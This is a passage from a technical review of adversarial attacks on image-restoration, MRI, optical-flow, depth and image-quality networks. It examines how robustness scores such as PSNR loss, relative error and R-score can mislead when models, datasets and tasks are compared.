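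Other evidence does point to failure. After 20 steps, NAFNet's output was further from the sharp photograph than a grey rectangle would be. Blur hardly changes the average brightness of a large region, so an output consistent with the input must get those averages about right. In a smooth region, an output with the right average and valid colours has a mean squared error of at most about 0.25. NAFNet's error averaged at least 0.26, which is hard to explain unless it got the brightness of whole regions wrong. The attacked images also contained grid patterns and mixed-up colours, which don't occur in natural photographs.

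The clearest evidence comes from an intermediate design between the Baseline network and NAFNet, its simplified version. This design barely removed any blur from unattacked photographs, which required little amplification, yet five attack steps reduced its PSNR to 6.02 dB.

Results for that network also show that a weak attack can be misleading. With a budget of 2/255, it was the best of three networks after one step, at 25.14 dB compared with 22.54 for NAFNet. After three steps it was the worst, at 10.37 dB compared with 18.80. The step size of 0.01 exceeded this smaller budget, so the search could not make fine adjustments. One variant's PSNR even rose from 20.96 to 21.58 dB between the third and fifth steps.

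Adversarial training, with attacked images making up half of each batch, lowered Restormer's performance on clean images by 1.7 dB and raised it under the 20-step attack by 14 dB. NAFNet improved by only 6.5 dB under the attack.

Agnihotri, Grabinski and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Aliases*, traced the artefacts to the layers that shrink and enlarge the image inside these networks. Shrinking an image improperly turns fine detail into false coarse patterns, called aliasing. When they made Restormer discard fine detail before shrinking, its PSNR under 20 steps of CosPGD rose from 7.59 to 14.66 dB, but its clean PSNR fell from 31.99 to 23.85 dB and its outputs stayed blurry. A version that kept fine detail on a separate path scored 29.95 dB on clean images but only 9.44 dB under attack. The same change made NAFNet slightly worse under attack, at 4.89 dB. Changing the enlarging layers to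 match gave nearly artefact-free images under strong attacks, but slightly reduced clean quality. They also warn against relying on PSNR, because two of the attacked networks had very similar PSNR values although one produced visibly more artefacts.

A denoising model can be stable by design. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) presents a network whose output never changes by more than its input does. Under attack, its output changed far less than those of Restormer and DnCNN, an older denoiser. Noise doesn't weaken any part of the image, so a denoiser doesn't need to amplify anything to be accurate. But a network with this limit could not by itself undo a blur that weakens stripes to a tenth of their original strength.

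### Why realistic and consistent outputs make a model sensitive

Ohayon and colleagues prove that sensitivity is unavoidable for some restoration models, whatever their architecture. The theorem covers deterministic models, which always return the same output for the same input, and degradations that lose information. It compares two distributions of image pairs, real ones (a sharp image and its degraded version) and the model's (its output and the same degraded input). W is the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one would have to shift the first distribution to obtain the second. A small W means that the outputs both look natural and fit their inputs. The theorem states that

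Lip(f) ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂,

where Lip(f) is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, and m₁ and m₂ are positive constants that don't depend on the model. The proof works roughly as follows.

1. Since the degradation loses information, some degraded images have two clearly different kinds of possible original, at least a distance β apart, and neither kind is negligibly rare.
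2. If the model's pairs closely resemble real pairs, there must be inputs near such a degraded image for which the model returns something like the first kind, and others for which it returns something like the second.
3. These inputs are at most a multiple of √W apart, while the outputs are almost β apart. Dividing one distance by the other gives the bound.

We can't use the theorem to calculate how sensitive a particular network must be, because nobody knows m₁ and m₂ for photographs. It also guarantees high sensitivity only at some input, not for a typical image.

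Realistic outputs alone don't require high sensitivity. In an example from the same paper, the "image" is a single number y with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input x is y plus noise with variance 1.

| Method | Output | Output change per unit of input change | Realistic spread of outputs | Pairs match real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared error | x/2 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Rescaled | x/√2 | 0.71 | Yes | No |
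| Random sampler | x/2 + w, with w drawn at random | 0.5 if w stays the same | Yes | Yes |

The rescaled method has exactly the right spread of outputs and is very stable, but it matches each output to a single noisy input, whereas a real noisy input can correspond to many outputs. A deterministic network trained to imitate the real pairs learned a steep zigzag function. The random sampler has the right spread and matches the real pairs without any steepness, so the trade-off applies only to deterministic models.

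To test the prediction on real networks, Ohayon and colleagues attacked 14 super-resolution models with a budget of 1/255. Models whose outputs were more realistic and consistent tended to amplify the perturbation more. Some models had poor outputs and still amplified it strongly, which a lower bound on amplification allows, and the main plots leave out those furthest from the trend. The paper's formula for average amplification divides plain L2 norms, and the output has 16 times as many pixels as the input, so a model that only repeated every pixel would have an amplification of 4. The result is therefore not the number of grey levels by which the output changes per grey level of input change, as the paper describes it.

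### When success means a different face

An attacked output can differ from the clean one and still be a valid answer, so Ohayon and colleagues also tested whether an attack could change a decision based on the output. They shrank 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels and added noise. GFPGAN, a face restorer known for realistic results, then enlarged them to 512 × 512. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255 and tried to make a classifier label the restored face "female". A different classifier judged the results, so the attack could not succeed merely by exploiting the first one. For comparison, they ran the same test on RRDB, a network that produces blurrier faces because they trained it only to minimise the average pixel error.

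| | GFPGAN | RRDB |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "female" before the attack | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| Labelled "female" after the attack | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| Changed from "male" to "female" | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| Changed from "female" to "male" | 0.4% | 7.5% |

All these percentages, including the 7.5%, are shares of the 1,000 images, since 59.1 + 5.3 − 7.5 is exactly 56.9. A caption in the paper can be read as saying that the 7.5% is a share of only the faces first labelled "female".

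The attack can succeed only on faces that start out labelled "male". It succeeded on about 25% of these for GFPGAN and 13% for RRDB, so the rise from 63.3% to 72.2% understates its success. The attack on GFPGAN clearly controlled the direction of the label changes, and some of the attacked faces acquired make-up and jewellery. For RRDB, about 13% of "male" labels and 13% of "female" labels changed, which is what an attack with no control over the direction would produce. Random noise of the same size might have had a similar effect. Counting changes in both directions hides this difference and makes RRDB look less robust than GFPGAN, with 12.8% of labels changed compared with 9.7%.

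A second attack, designed to make the faces look older, raised the average predicted age from 32.3 to 38.8 years for GFPGAN and from 30.0 to 33.9 for RRDB. GFPGAN's shift was larger in years, but the predicted ages of RRDB's clean outputs varied less. Measured in standard deviations of the clean predictions, the shifts were similar, at 1.1 for GFPGAN and 1.0 for RRDB.

Neither experiment shows that GFPGAN returned a face inconsistent with its input, because a noisy 32 × 32 image may fit faces of either gender and of different ages. Ohayon and colleagues use this ambiguity to see a range of faces that fit an input, by altering it slightly several times. A changed label is still a failure for a system that acts on the label. The most direct score for such a system would be the share of attacked outputs whose label differs from that of the original photograph.

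### Restorers with random outputs

Many newer restorers start from random noise and return a different image on each run, so comparing one clean run with one attacked run would mix the effect of the attack with ordinary variation between runs. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same random seed for both runs. Its score, the gain, is the output change divided by the input change (the Lipschitz quotient) under that shared seed.

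The attacks on face restorers used 3,000 images and an RMS budget of 0.01. The last column shows the change in LPIPS from the clean output to the attacked output.

| Method | Mean gain | Highest gain | LPIPS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | 3.01 | 7.53 | 0.111 |
| DiffBIR | 0.90 | 10.28 | 0.015 |
| PMRF | 0.47 | 2.91 | 0.009 |
| Flow-from-Y | 0.52 | 1.74 | 0.016 |
| Flow-from-Y, stabilised | 0.47 | 1.16 | 0.012 |
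| BayesFlow | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| BayesFlow, stabilised | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.002 |

GFPGAN is deterministic, while the other methods in the table use random noise. Their lower average gains fit the example of the random sampler, but randomness doesn't guarantee stability, since ELIR also adds noise and had a mean gain of 12.82. The ranking also depends on whether methods are compared by mean or maximum gain, because DiffBIR has a much lower mean than GFPGAN but a higher maximum.

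All these gains are probably far below the worst case. The attack had no access to gradients, so it estimated them from 20 pairs of test runs, with each pair testing one random direction in the space of the image's 786,432 colour values. This search may do little better than random noise, which restorers learn to suppress. The gains below 1 are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Hotegni and colleagues developed the stabilised versions themselves. Flow-from-Y adds noise to the degraded image and then moves it step by step towards a sharp one, following a learned velocity field. They prove that an input change can grow by a factor of at most e^ρ during this process, where ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the field. A tenfold amplification, like that of the exact inverse, therefore needs a ρ of at least 2.3. Their training discourages a large ρ but doesn't guarantee a small one. It lowered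 Flow-from-Y's PSNR on clean images by 0.31 dB. BayesFlow, which starts from pure noise and uses the degraded image at every step, lost 2.32 dB, and its mean gain rose slightly.

Fixing the seed isolates the effect of the input but assumes the attacker knows the seed, which a real attacker may not. If the restorer draws a new seed for every image, an attack matters only if it changes what the model tends to produce. An evaluator could restore the clean and the attacked input with many seeds each and compare, for example, how often the restored face is labeled "female". The variation between seeds on the clean input shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

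### Invented and erased structures in medical images

In medical imaging, a small false detail can matter more than a large average error. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records the spatial frequencies of the image but usually skips many of them to save time, and a reconstruction network fills in the rest. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) shows two errors from earlier work: an extra fold in a brain and a torn meniscus missing from a knee reconstruction.

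Their own attack inserts a false detail, a short white line in the middle of the image. It minimises the sum of two terms:

- inside a mask around the line, the mean squared distance to a target image that contains the line
- outside the mask, the mean squared deviation from the clean reconstruction

The study attacked two networks, UNet and VarNet, on knee and brain scans and compared the clean and attacked reconstructions. Its baseline was zero-filling, which sets the missing frequencies to zero and transforms the data into an image without any network.

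| Network and data | PSNR between zero-filled images | PSNR between reconstructions | SSIM between reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, knee, one receiver coil | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.95 |
| UNet, knee, several coils | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.82 |
| UNet, brain, several coils | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.68 |
| VarNet, knee, several coils | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.93 |
| VarNet, brain, several coils | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.98 |

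The perturbation hardly changed the zero-filled images but changed the reconstructions considerably. On brain scans, UNet amplified the change by a factor of about 60 and VarNet by about 8, if both PSNR values use the same brightness scale. These figures measure how much the images changed, so they don't show whether the attacked reconstruction was less accurate than the zero-filled image.

They also don't show whether the line appeared. Buğday and colleagues infer that it did because the final value of the objective was almost always 10⁻⁸ or less. But with a perturbation limit of 10⁻⁶ and a PSNR of 55.6 dB, the maximum brightness in the single-coil scans is at most about 0.0006, assuming the usual Fourier transform, which preserves the overall size of a signal. At an objective of 10⁻⁸, the line could still be off by a sixth of that maximum or more. Comparing the objective before and after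 the attack would be more informative. The example images are better evidence. They show distortions well beyond the mask that look like real anatomy, including false folds in the brain and altered knee joints.

A hospital would have no clean version of an attacked scan, so Buğday and colleagues compared each network's reconstruction with one from total variation, a classical method that favours images with few abrupt changes. These comparisons could not identify the attacked scans, because PSNR, SSIM and normalised error were distributed almost identically for clean and attacked data. A short line covers too few pixels to noticeably affect these measures, which are averaged over the image. A better test would insert or remove a real abnormality, as they suggest for future work, and count how often a radiologist's diagnosis changes.

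Researchers disagree about whether networks are less stable than classical methods. According to Buğday and colleagues, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2022) found networks resilient to adversarial perturbations, while Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) found that both networks and classical methods are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. The second result is a reason to test each method with an attack designed for it.

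Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2025) connect the instability to images that the scanner cannot detect. If a structure consists entirely of frequencies that the scanner skipped, scans with and without it produce the same data, so no deterministic method can reconstruct both correctly. They prove that better performance can make hallucinations more likely, and that hallucinations are not confined to highly unusual inputs. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that hallucinations also occurred without an attacker when a standard network deblurred small photographs with increasing amounts of noise. A network trained to withstand such changes had a similar error at low noise and still returned coherent images at high noise, so at least some hallucinations are avoidable.

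## Comparing scores across models, datasets and tasks

Suppose one attack adds 4 pixels to a flow error, another adds 3 pixels to a disparity error, and a third lowers a restored image's PSNR by 12 dB. These scores are not directly comparable. The drop in decibels expresses a ratio of squared colour errors. Flow and disparity errors are both in pixels, but flow depends on a point's motion between two frames and disparity on its distance from the camera. An evaluator has to convert the scores before ranking the models by vulnerability, and the choice of conversion can change the ranking.

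An attack on two tasks produces two scores with no common scale. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tests camouflage for cars. Camouflage optimised against two object detectors cut the detection score from 93.78 to 41.49 out of 100 and changed the car's estimated depth by 7.92. Camouflage optimised against one detector and a depth network cut the detection score only to 46.13 but changed the depth by 56.68. Ranking the two requires deciding how much depth error is worth 4.6 points of detection, which the results don't establish, although the second attack looks better overall. The direction of success can also differ between tasks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports depth errors of 0.46 and 0.49 before its attack, and segmentation scores of 0.42 and 0.45. These numbers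 are similar, but the attacker wants to raise the depth errors and lower the segmentation scores.

### The same unit on different data

Scores in pixels depend on image resolution, even within one task. Halving the width and height of the frames also halves every motion vector. A 4-pixel increase in error would then become 2 pixels if the network made the same mistakes, though it probably wouldn't make exactly the same ones. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used the same input size for all the models they trained for comparison, because input size itself affects robustness.

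Scores also depend on how much motion there is between frames. Yi and colleagues ran RAFT on GoPro videos at 10 and 30 frames per second. JPEG compression changed its output by 3.1 pixels at 10 frames per second and 1.3 pixels at 30. Points travel farther between frames at the lower rate, which leaves room for larger errors.

Differences between datasets can be just as large. Yi and colleagues took the version of RAFT that RobustSpring had tested and ran it on KITTI images with three corruptions. The corruptions changed the images about as much as in RobustSpring, as measured by SSIM. JPEG compression moved RAFT's output by 10.6 pixels on KITTI, against 3.2 on RobustSpring's rendered scenes. Spatter on the lens moved it by 17.2 and 8.0 pixels, respectively, while frosted-glass blur had nearly the same effect on both, at 1.08 and 1.05. Scores therefore can't be converted between the two datasets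 with a single factor.

Comparing ranks instead of scores doesn't solve this either. For five flow models that Yi and colleagues tested on both KITTI and GoPro, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.30, which is indistinguishable from chance with only five models.

### Four scores for two attacks

A made-up example shows how the usual conversions can disagree. Suppose one attack raises a flow network's error from 1 to 5 pixels on scenes with an average motion of 30 pixels, while random noise of the same size raises the error by 0.5 pixels. Another attack raises a stereo network's error from 0.5 to 3.5 pixels on scenes with an average disparity of 10 pixels, while noise raises it by 1 pixel.

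| | Flow | Disparity | Looks more vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4 px | 3 px | Flow |
| Increase ÷ clean error | 4 | 6 | Disparity |
| Increase ÷ average output | 13% | 30% | Disparity |
| Increase ÷ increase from noise | 8 | 3 | Flow |

All four rows are correct, and each measures something different. For example, the second row measures how much worse the model has become relative to its normal performance, and the fourth measures how much the attacker gained by optimising the perturbation.

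### Dividing by the clean error

Yi and colleagues define two relative scores, which in the notation used so far are

relative deviation = D / E₀ and relative increase in error = (E − E₀) / E₀.

Both remove the unit, and neither changes if an evaluator rescales all the outputs. But a model can get worse on both simply by becoming more accurate. This happened when Yi and colleagues fine-tuned RAFT on clean KITTI frames and tested it under JPEG compression:

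| RAFT under JPEG compression | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 4.3 px | 1.8 px |
| Error under compression | 10.3 px | 5.6 px |
| Deviation | 7.6 px | 4.6 px |
| Relative deviation | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Relative increase in error | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The fine-tuned network is more accurate with and without compression, and its output changes less under compression. Only the ratios got worse, because the clean error fell by more than half. Farnebäck's algorithm has a high clean error of 25.6 pixels, so its relative deviation under compression is only 0.09, compared with 1.27 for the fine-tuned DPFlow. Yet its error under compression is 26 pixels, compared with 2.7 for DPFlow.

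A loss of PSNR is already a ratio of this kind. For a single image, the 12 dB loss means that the root-mean-square error has grown fourfold. One could therefore rank the three attacks by how much they increase the error, which is fourfold for restoration, fivefold for flow and sevenfold for disparity. This ranking has the same weakness, since a restoration model with a lower clean error would lose more decibels even if its image quality under attack were the same.

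Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss, in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow* (2025), avoid the division. They study how flow models cope with unfamiliar datasets, and found that accuracy on familiar data largely predicts accuracy on new data. They fit this trend across 20 model variants and score each model by its distance from it:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − accuracy predicted by the trend.

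The same approach could work for attacks, with clean accuracy in place of accuracy on familiar data. An accurate model would then lose points only if it did worse under attack than other models with similar clean accuracy. But a score of zero would mean only that a model was typical of those tested, so a typical flow network and a typical stereo network would both get zero even if every flow network were far more fragile than the stereo networks. Bauer and colleagues refit the trend for each new dataset and advise comparing robustness only within a dataset.

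Their accuracy measure, WAUC, is itself an attempt at a common scale, since it runs from 0 to 100%. It takes the share of pixels whose error is within each of 100 limits, from 0.05 to 5 pixels, and averages these shares, giving the strictest limits the most weight. If every pixel in the made-up example had exactly the average error, WAUC would fall from 66% to almost 0% for flow and from 83% to 10% for disparity. Disparity loses more points, but flow loses a larger share of its score. Like an outlier rate, WAUC eventually stops falling as errors grow, in its case once all errors exceed 5 pixels.

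### Dividing by the output or the input

Dividing by the average output gives a percentage that is easy to understand, but it is unreliable when the scene contains almost no motion, as is the share of the distance closed in a targeted attack. The percentage is meaningless for colours, and for depth models with an arbitrary shift, because their zero point has no meaning in the scene.

In the GoPro test, this division reversed the result. Yi and colleagues divided the deviation for each pair of frames by the average motion that RAFT predicted on the clean frames. Under compression, this gave 9.5% at 10 frames per second and 14.4% at 30, so the 30 fps video now seemed harder for the network. When they instead compared pairs with similar predicted motion, the 10 fps video still had the larger deviation under compression, but the gap shrank from 1.8 to 0.6 pixels. Matching pairs by motion is safer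 than dividing because it doesn't assume that errors grow in proportion to motion, but both methods rely on RAFT's own motion estimates.

An evaluator could also divide by the largest possible output. In the made-up example, if disparity can reach 200 pixels and flow 400, the increases are 1.5% and 1% of the range. If the evaluator lowers the flow limit to 200, the flow figure doubles to 2%, more than the disparity figure. The evaluator therefore needs an independent reason for choosing a range, but flow networks often have no fixed limit.

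Dividing by the input change, as the Lipschitz quotient does, corrects for different budgets but not for different outputs. If both attacks in the example used a budget of 8/255, dividing by it would not change the ratio of 4 pixels to 3 pixels. Equal input changes can also differ greatly in how much useful information they destroy. Yi and colleagues adjusted JPEG compression and a change in colour saturation to give images with nearly the same PSNR and SSIM. Compression moved RAFT's output by 8.0 pixels, while the saturation change moved it by 1.4.

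### Dividing by the effect of noise

Dividing an attack's effect by the effect of random noise removes the output's unit and accounts for how easily the output moves in general. But it also makes a model look worse if it is less sensitive to noise. If training halved the effect of noise on the flow network in the example from 0.5 to 0.25 pixels, and the attack's effect stayed at 4 pixels, the ratio would double from 8 to 16.

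The ratio also depends on the size of the input. For a linear model, it grows with the square root of the number of input values. Flow and stereo networks take two images and a monocular depth network takes one, so at the same resolution the ratio would be √2 times as large for flow and stereo, only because they have twice as many input values. When noise has almost no effect, the ratio depends mostly on how precisely the evaluator measured that small effect.

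### One attack on depth and flow models

*BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked four depth models and three flow models with the same method. The attacker sees only a model's outputs, so the method has to estimate gradients instead of computing them. It starts with a patch of randomly coloured stripes, tries small random changes to one square at a time, and estimates a gradient from how the output changes. Each patch has to work on many scenes.

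The reference output is the model's prediction for the same image with a plain black patch in the same place. The score therefore leaves out the effect of covering part of the scene, which any patch would have. For depth, the score is the average change in predicted distance, in metres, and it counts only if the patch seems farther away. For flow, it is the average length of the change in the motion vector, in pixels. Both scores cover only the patched area. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to a million queries and tested the patches on 100 new KITTI scenes. These are the results for patches covering 2% of the image, along with those of a white-box attack:

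| Model | BadPart | White-box attack | BadPart's share of the white-box result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 (depth) | 89.8 m | 91.0 m | 99% |
| DepthHints (depth) | 70.4 m | 90.2 m | 78% |
| SQLDepth (depth) | 54.1 m | 61.1 m | 89% |
| PlaneDepth (depth) | 46.9 m | 90.2 m | 52% |
| FlowNetC (flow) | 1,212 px | 3,585 px | 34% |
| FlowNet2 (flow) | 32.4 px | 725 px | 4% |
| PWC-Net (flow) | 5.3 px | 149 px | 4% |

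Depth models are probably easier to attack without gradients, but the last column, which has no unit, exaggerates the difference because of a ceiling on their outputs. The white-box attack ended at 90 to 91 metres on three of the four depth models, which suggests that these models can't output much larger distances. Two attacks that reach the same limit get similar scores even if one is much stronger. Flow has no such limit here. The white-box attack on FlowNetC produced motion nearly three times as long as the 1,242-pixel width of KITTI images, far beyond any point in the second frame.

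The results also show that dividing by the effect of a weak perturbation can give unstable ratios. Cheng and colleagues ran an older attack, GenAttack, which had almost no effect. It changed Monodepth2's output by 0.01 metres, DepthHints' by 0.76 metres and FlowNet2's by 1.65 pixels. If GenAttack were used in place of noise, BadPart's ratio would be about 9,000 for Monodepth2, 93 for DepthHints and 20 for FlowNet2. The ratios for the two depth models differ by a factor of about 100, almost entirely because GenAttack's effect, the denominator, is so much smaller on Monodepth2.

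Cheng and colleagues used a relative score for a Google service that estimates depth in portraits. After 50,000 queries, the patch lowered the estimated distance of the area it covered by 43.5%, which they report as a drop from 0.431 to 0.243 cm. Portraits aren't taken from less than half a centimetre away, so the service's output is probably not in real centimetres, and the percentage is more useful, provided that zero in the output means zero distance. The percentage can't be compared with the 89.8 metres for Monodepth2, partly because this attack made the covered area seem closer, and a distance can't fall by more than 100%.

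### Attacks on image-quality models

Image-quality models give a picture a score meant to match human opinion, and some do so without an original for comparison. An attacker tries to raise the score without improving the picture, for example to win a competition between image-processing methods. Each model has its own arbitrary scale, so researchers in this field had to normalise scores from the start.

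Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2024), tested 15 such models with nine attacks. They first rescaled each model's scores so that unattacked images ranged from 0 to 1, then adjusted the distributions to have the same shape. With s for the rescaled score before the attack and s′ for the score after it, three of their measures are averages over all images of

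- absolute gain: s′ − s
- relative gain: (s′ − s) / (s + 1)
- R-score: log₁₀(max(1 − s′, s) / |s′ − s|), where a higher value means a more robust model

The 1 in the second denominator prevents division by zero, but it also limits how much the starting score matters. A gain of 0.3 becomes 0.27 when the starting score is 0.1 and 0.16 when it is 0.9. Dividing by the starting score alone would give 3 and 0.33.

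Here are the results for six of the models, with their rank among all 15 in brackets:

| Model | Absolute gain | Relative gain | R-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 (1) | 0.078 (1) | 0.986 (4) |
| NIMA | 0.170 (2) | 0.115 (2) | 1.152 (2) |
| META-IQA | 0.241 (5) | 0.182 (5) | 1.168 (1) |
| KONCEPT | 0.328 (8) | 0.227 (8) | 0.584 (10) |
| VSFA | 0.899 (14) | 0.611 (14) | 0.659 (9) |
| FPR | 2.591 (15) | 1.730 (15) | −0.229 (15) |

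VSFA's average gain is almost three times KONCEPT's, but VSFA has the better R-score. This is because the R-score uses a logarithm, so an attack that barely changes the model's output for an image produces a very high value for that image, which can outweigh large failures elsewhere. VSFA hardly responded to one type of universal perturbation that clearly affected KONCEPT, while repeated gradient-sign steps moved VSFA much more. The R-score is therefore a poor choice if the attacker can pick the attack.

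Antsiferova and colleagues describe the R-score as comparing the largest allowable change with the actual change, but the printed formula doesn't quite do this. If an attack raises a score from 0.2 to 0.9, the largest possible change from the starting point is 0.8. The formula uses 0.2 because it subtracts the attacked score, rather than the original score, from 1.

MANIQA's first place also needs a caveat, because some attacks lowered its score and these negative gains cancel part of the positive ones. The Wasserstein distance between the scores before and after the attacks avoids this cancellation, and by that measure NIMA is slightly ahead, at 0.170 against MANIQA's 0.175. FPR is last by every measure. Its average gain of 2.6 is more than twice the range of scores for unattacked images, so the range of clean scores doesn't limit how far an attack can shift a score.

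Konstantinov, Lavrushkin and Vatolin, in *Image robustness to adversarial attacks on no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024), studied which images are easy to attack. They divide an image's gain in score by its starting score plus 0.00001, so an image that starts at zero and gains 0.3 gets 30,000. To keep such values from dominating, they convert the gains into grades. An attack that fails to raise the score gets 0. Of the remaining gains for each combination of model and attack, the lowest quarter get 1, the middle half get 2 and the highest quarter get 3. They then average each image's grades over five models and four attacks.

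These scores can be used to compare images but not models or tasks, because successful attacks on a robust model get the same mix of 1s, 2s and 3s as those on a fragile one.

### Models that perform several tasks

Some networks produce several outputs from one image, such as depth, surface direction and a class for every pixel. A single perturbation then attacks all the tasks with the same budget, which removes one obstacle to comparing them. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested 935 combinations of 11 such tasks. They rejected success rates because most of these tasks would need a hand-picked threshold, and defined relative task vulnerability as

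v = average over images of (error under attack − clean error) / clean error.

This resembles the relative increase in error that Yi and colleagues use, but it averages the ratios for each image instead of dividing the average increase by the average clean error. Suppose two images have clean errors of 0.1 and 10, and an attack adds 1 to both. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, so v is 5.05. Dividing the averages gives about 0.2, and v is about 25 times larger because the first image has such a small clean error.

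Ghamizi and colleagues propose v for comparing two models on the same task, and it is less suitable for ranking different tasks. They let each task use its own error function, such as the mean squared error for depth. If an attack doubles the depth error at every pixel, v is 100% with the mean absolute error and 300% with the mean squared error. For segmentation they suggest 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions, which can't exceed 1. A model with an overlap of 0.5 on clean images therefore can't score above 100%, while one with an overlap of 0.9 can reach 900%.

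Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, state that no single metric measures success across tasks the way a success rate does for one. They use the average relative change as well, and they build it into the attack. An attack on the plain sum of the losses mostly damaged segmentation, whose gradient was the largest. Their attack divides each task's gradient by its loss Lᵢ before adding them up:

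direction = sign(Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ / Lᵢ)

Multiplying a task's loss by a constant no longer matters, so the choice of units doesn't either. Squaring the loss still matters, because ∇(L²)/L² = 2∇L/L, which doubles the task's weight. Tasks with a low clean loss also get more weight, so the attack does well on a score that favours the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced the drop in performance from 47–106% to 6–29%. That is a large improvement on their scale, but an average like this can't show whether depth or segmentation gained more.

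The number of outputs can affect the comparison too. Mao and colleagues measure vulnerability as the largest change in the loss averaged over M outputs. For small perturbations, and under simplifying assumptions, they show that it is proportional to

√((1 + (2/M) · Σ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ)) / M),

where rᵢ is the gradient of output i's loss and the sum runs over all pairs of outputs. If the gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average, and vulnerability falls as 1/√M. A map with 10,000 such outputs would look ten times as robust as one with 100, even if each output were equally easy to attack alone. If all the gradients are identical, the number of outputs makes no difference. Neighbouring pixels are somewhere in between, so a dense depth map may look more robust than a single number partly because of the averaging.

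Mao and colleagues concluded that training on more tasks makes a model more robust. Ghamizi and colleagues confirmed this for L2 attacks but not for L∞ attacks. With two larger networks, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than models trained on that task alone. Whether a second task improves robustness therefore depends on the attack norm.

### Downstream outcomes

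Another way to compare attacks across tasks is to measure their effect on the system that uses the model's output. For example, a car may fail to brake for an obstacle because of a wrong flow field, a wrong disparity map or a badly restored image. The share of runs in which the car fails to brake can be compared across all three tasks.

Such outcomes also show which errors matter. Suppose a car brakes when it estimates that the nearest obstacle is less than 20 metres away. An attack that changes the estimate from 10 to 19 metres causes a 9-metre error but no accident, because the car still brakes. Changing it from 19 to 21 metres causes only a 2-metre error, but the car doesn't brake and may crash. Similarly, a program that recognises actions from flow might ignore a large, uniform shift that looks like a turning camera, but confuse waving with pointing after a small change around the hand.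 An attack optimised for the largest average error may miss these small but harmful changes, so attacks should be optimised against the whole system where possible.

For image-quality models, a natural outcome to measure is false ordering, Antsiferova and colleagues' term for when a model ranks two images the opposite way from people. Measuring it doesn't require a common score range. But how often an attack causes false ordering depends on which images are compared, since a small gain in score can move an image past one that scored slightly higher but not past one that scored much higher.

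Every downstream score depends on circumstances in the same way. Mao and colleagues point out that a car with both object classification and depth estimation can still rely on one if an attacker fools the other. But they also note that getting a traffic light's colour wrong may cause an accident even if every other output is correct.

Suppose an attack hides an obstacle from car A's camera in 40% of runs, but the car also has radar, which independently misses 5% of obstacles. If either sensor is enough to trigger braking, the car fails to brake in 2% of runs. Car B has no radar, and the attack hides the obstacle from its camera in 10% of runs, so it fails to brake in 10%. Car B is less safe under this attack although its vision model is more robust. To compare the vision models, an evaluator has to test each one in the same car and leave everything else unchanged, including the braking rule.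 The evaluator also needs to measure the failure rate without an attack, because some failures may have other causes.

Estimating a failure rate from yes-or-no outcomes also takes many runs. If a car brakes correctly in all 20 attacked runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Measuring the deviation of the depth map in those same runs could show that the obstacle had almost disappeared from it.
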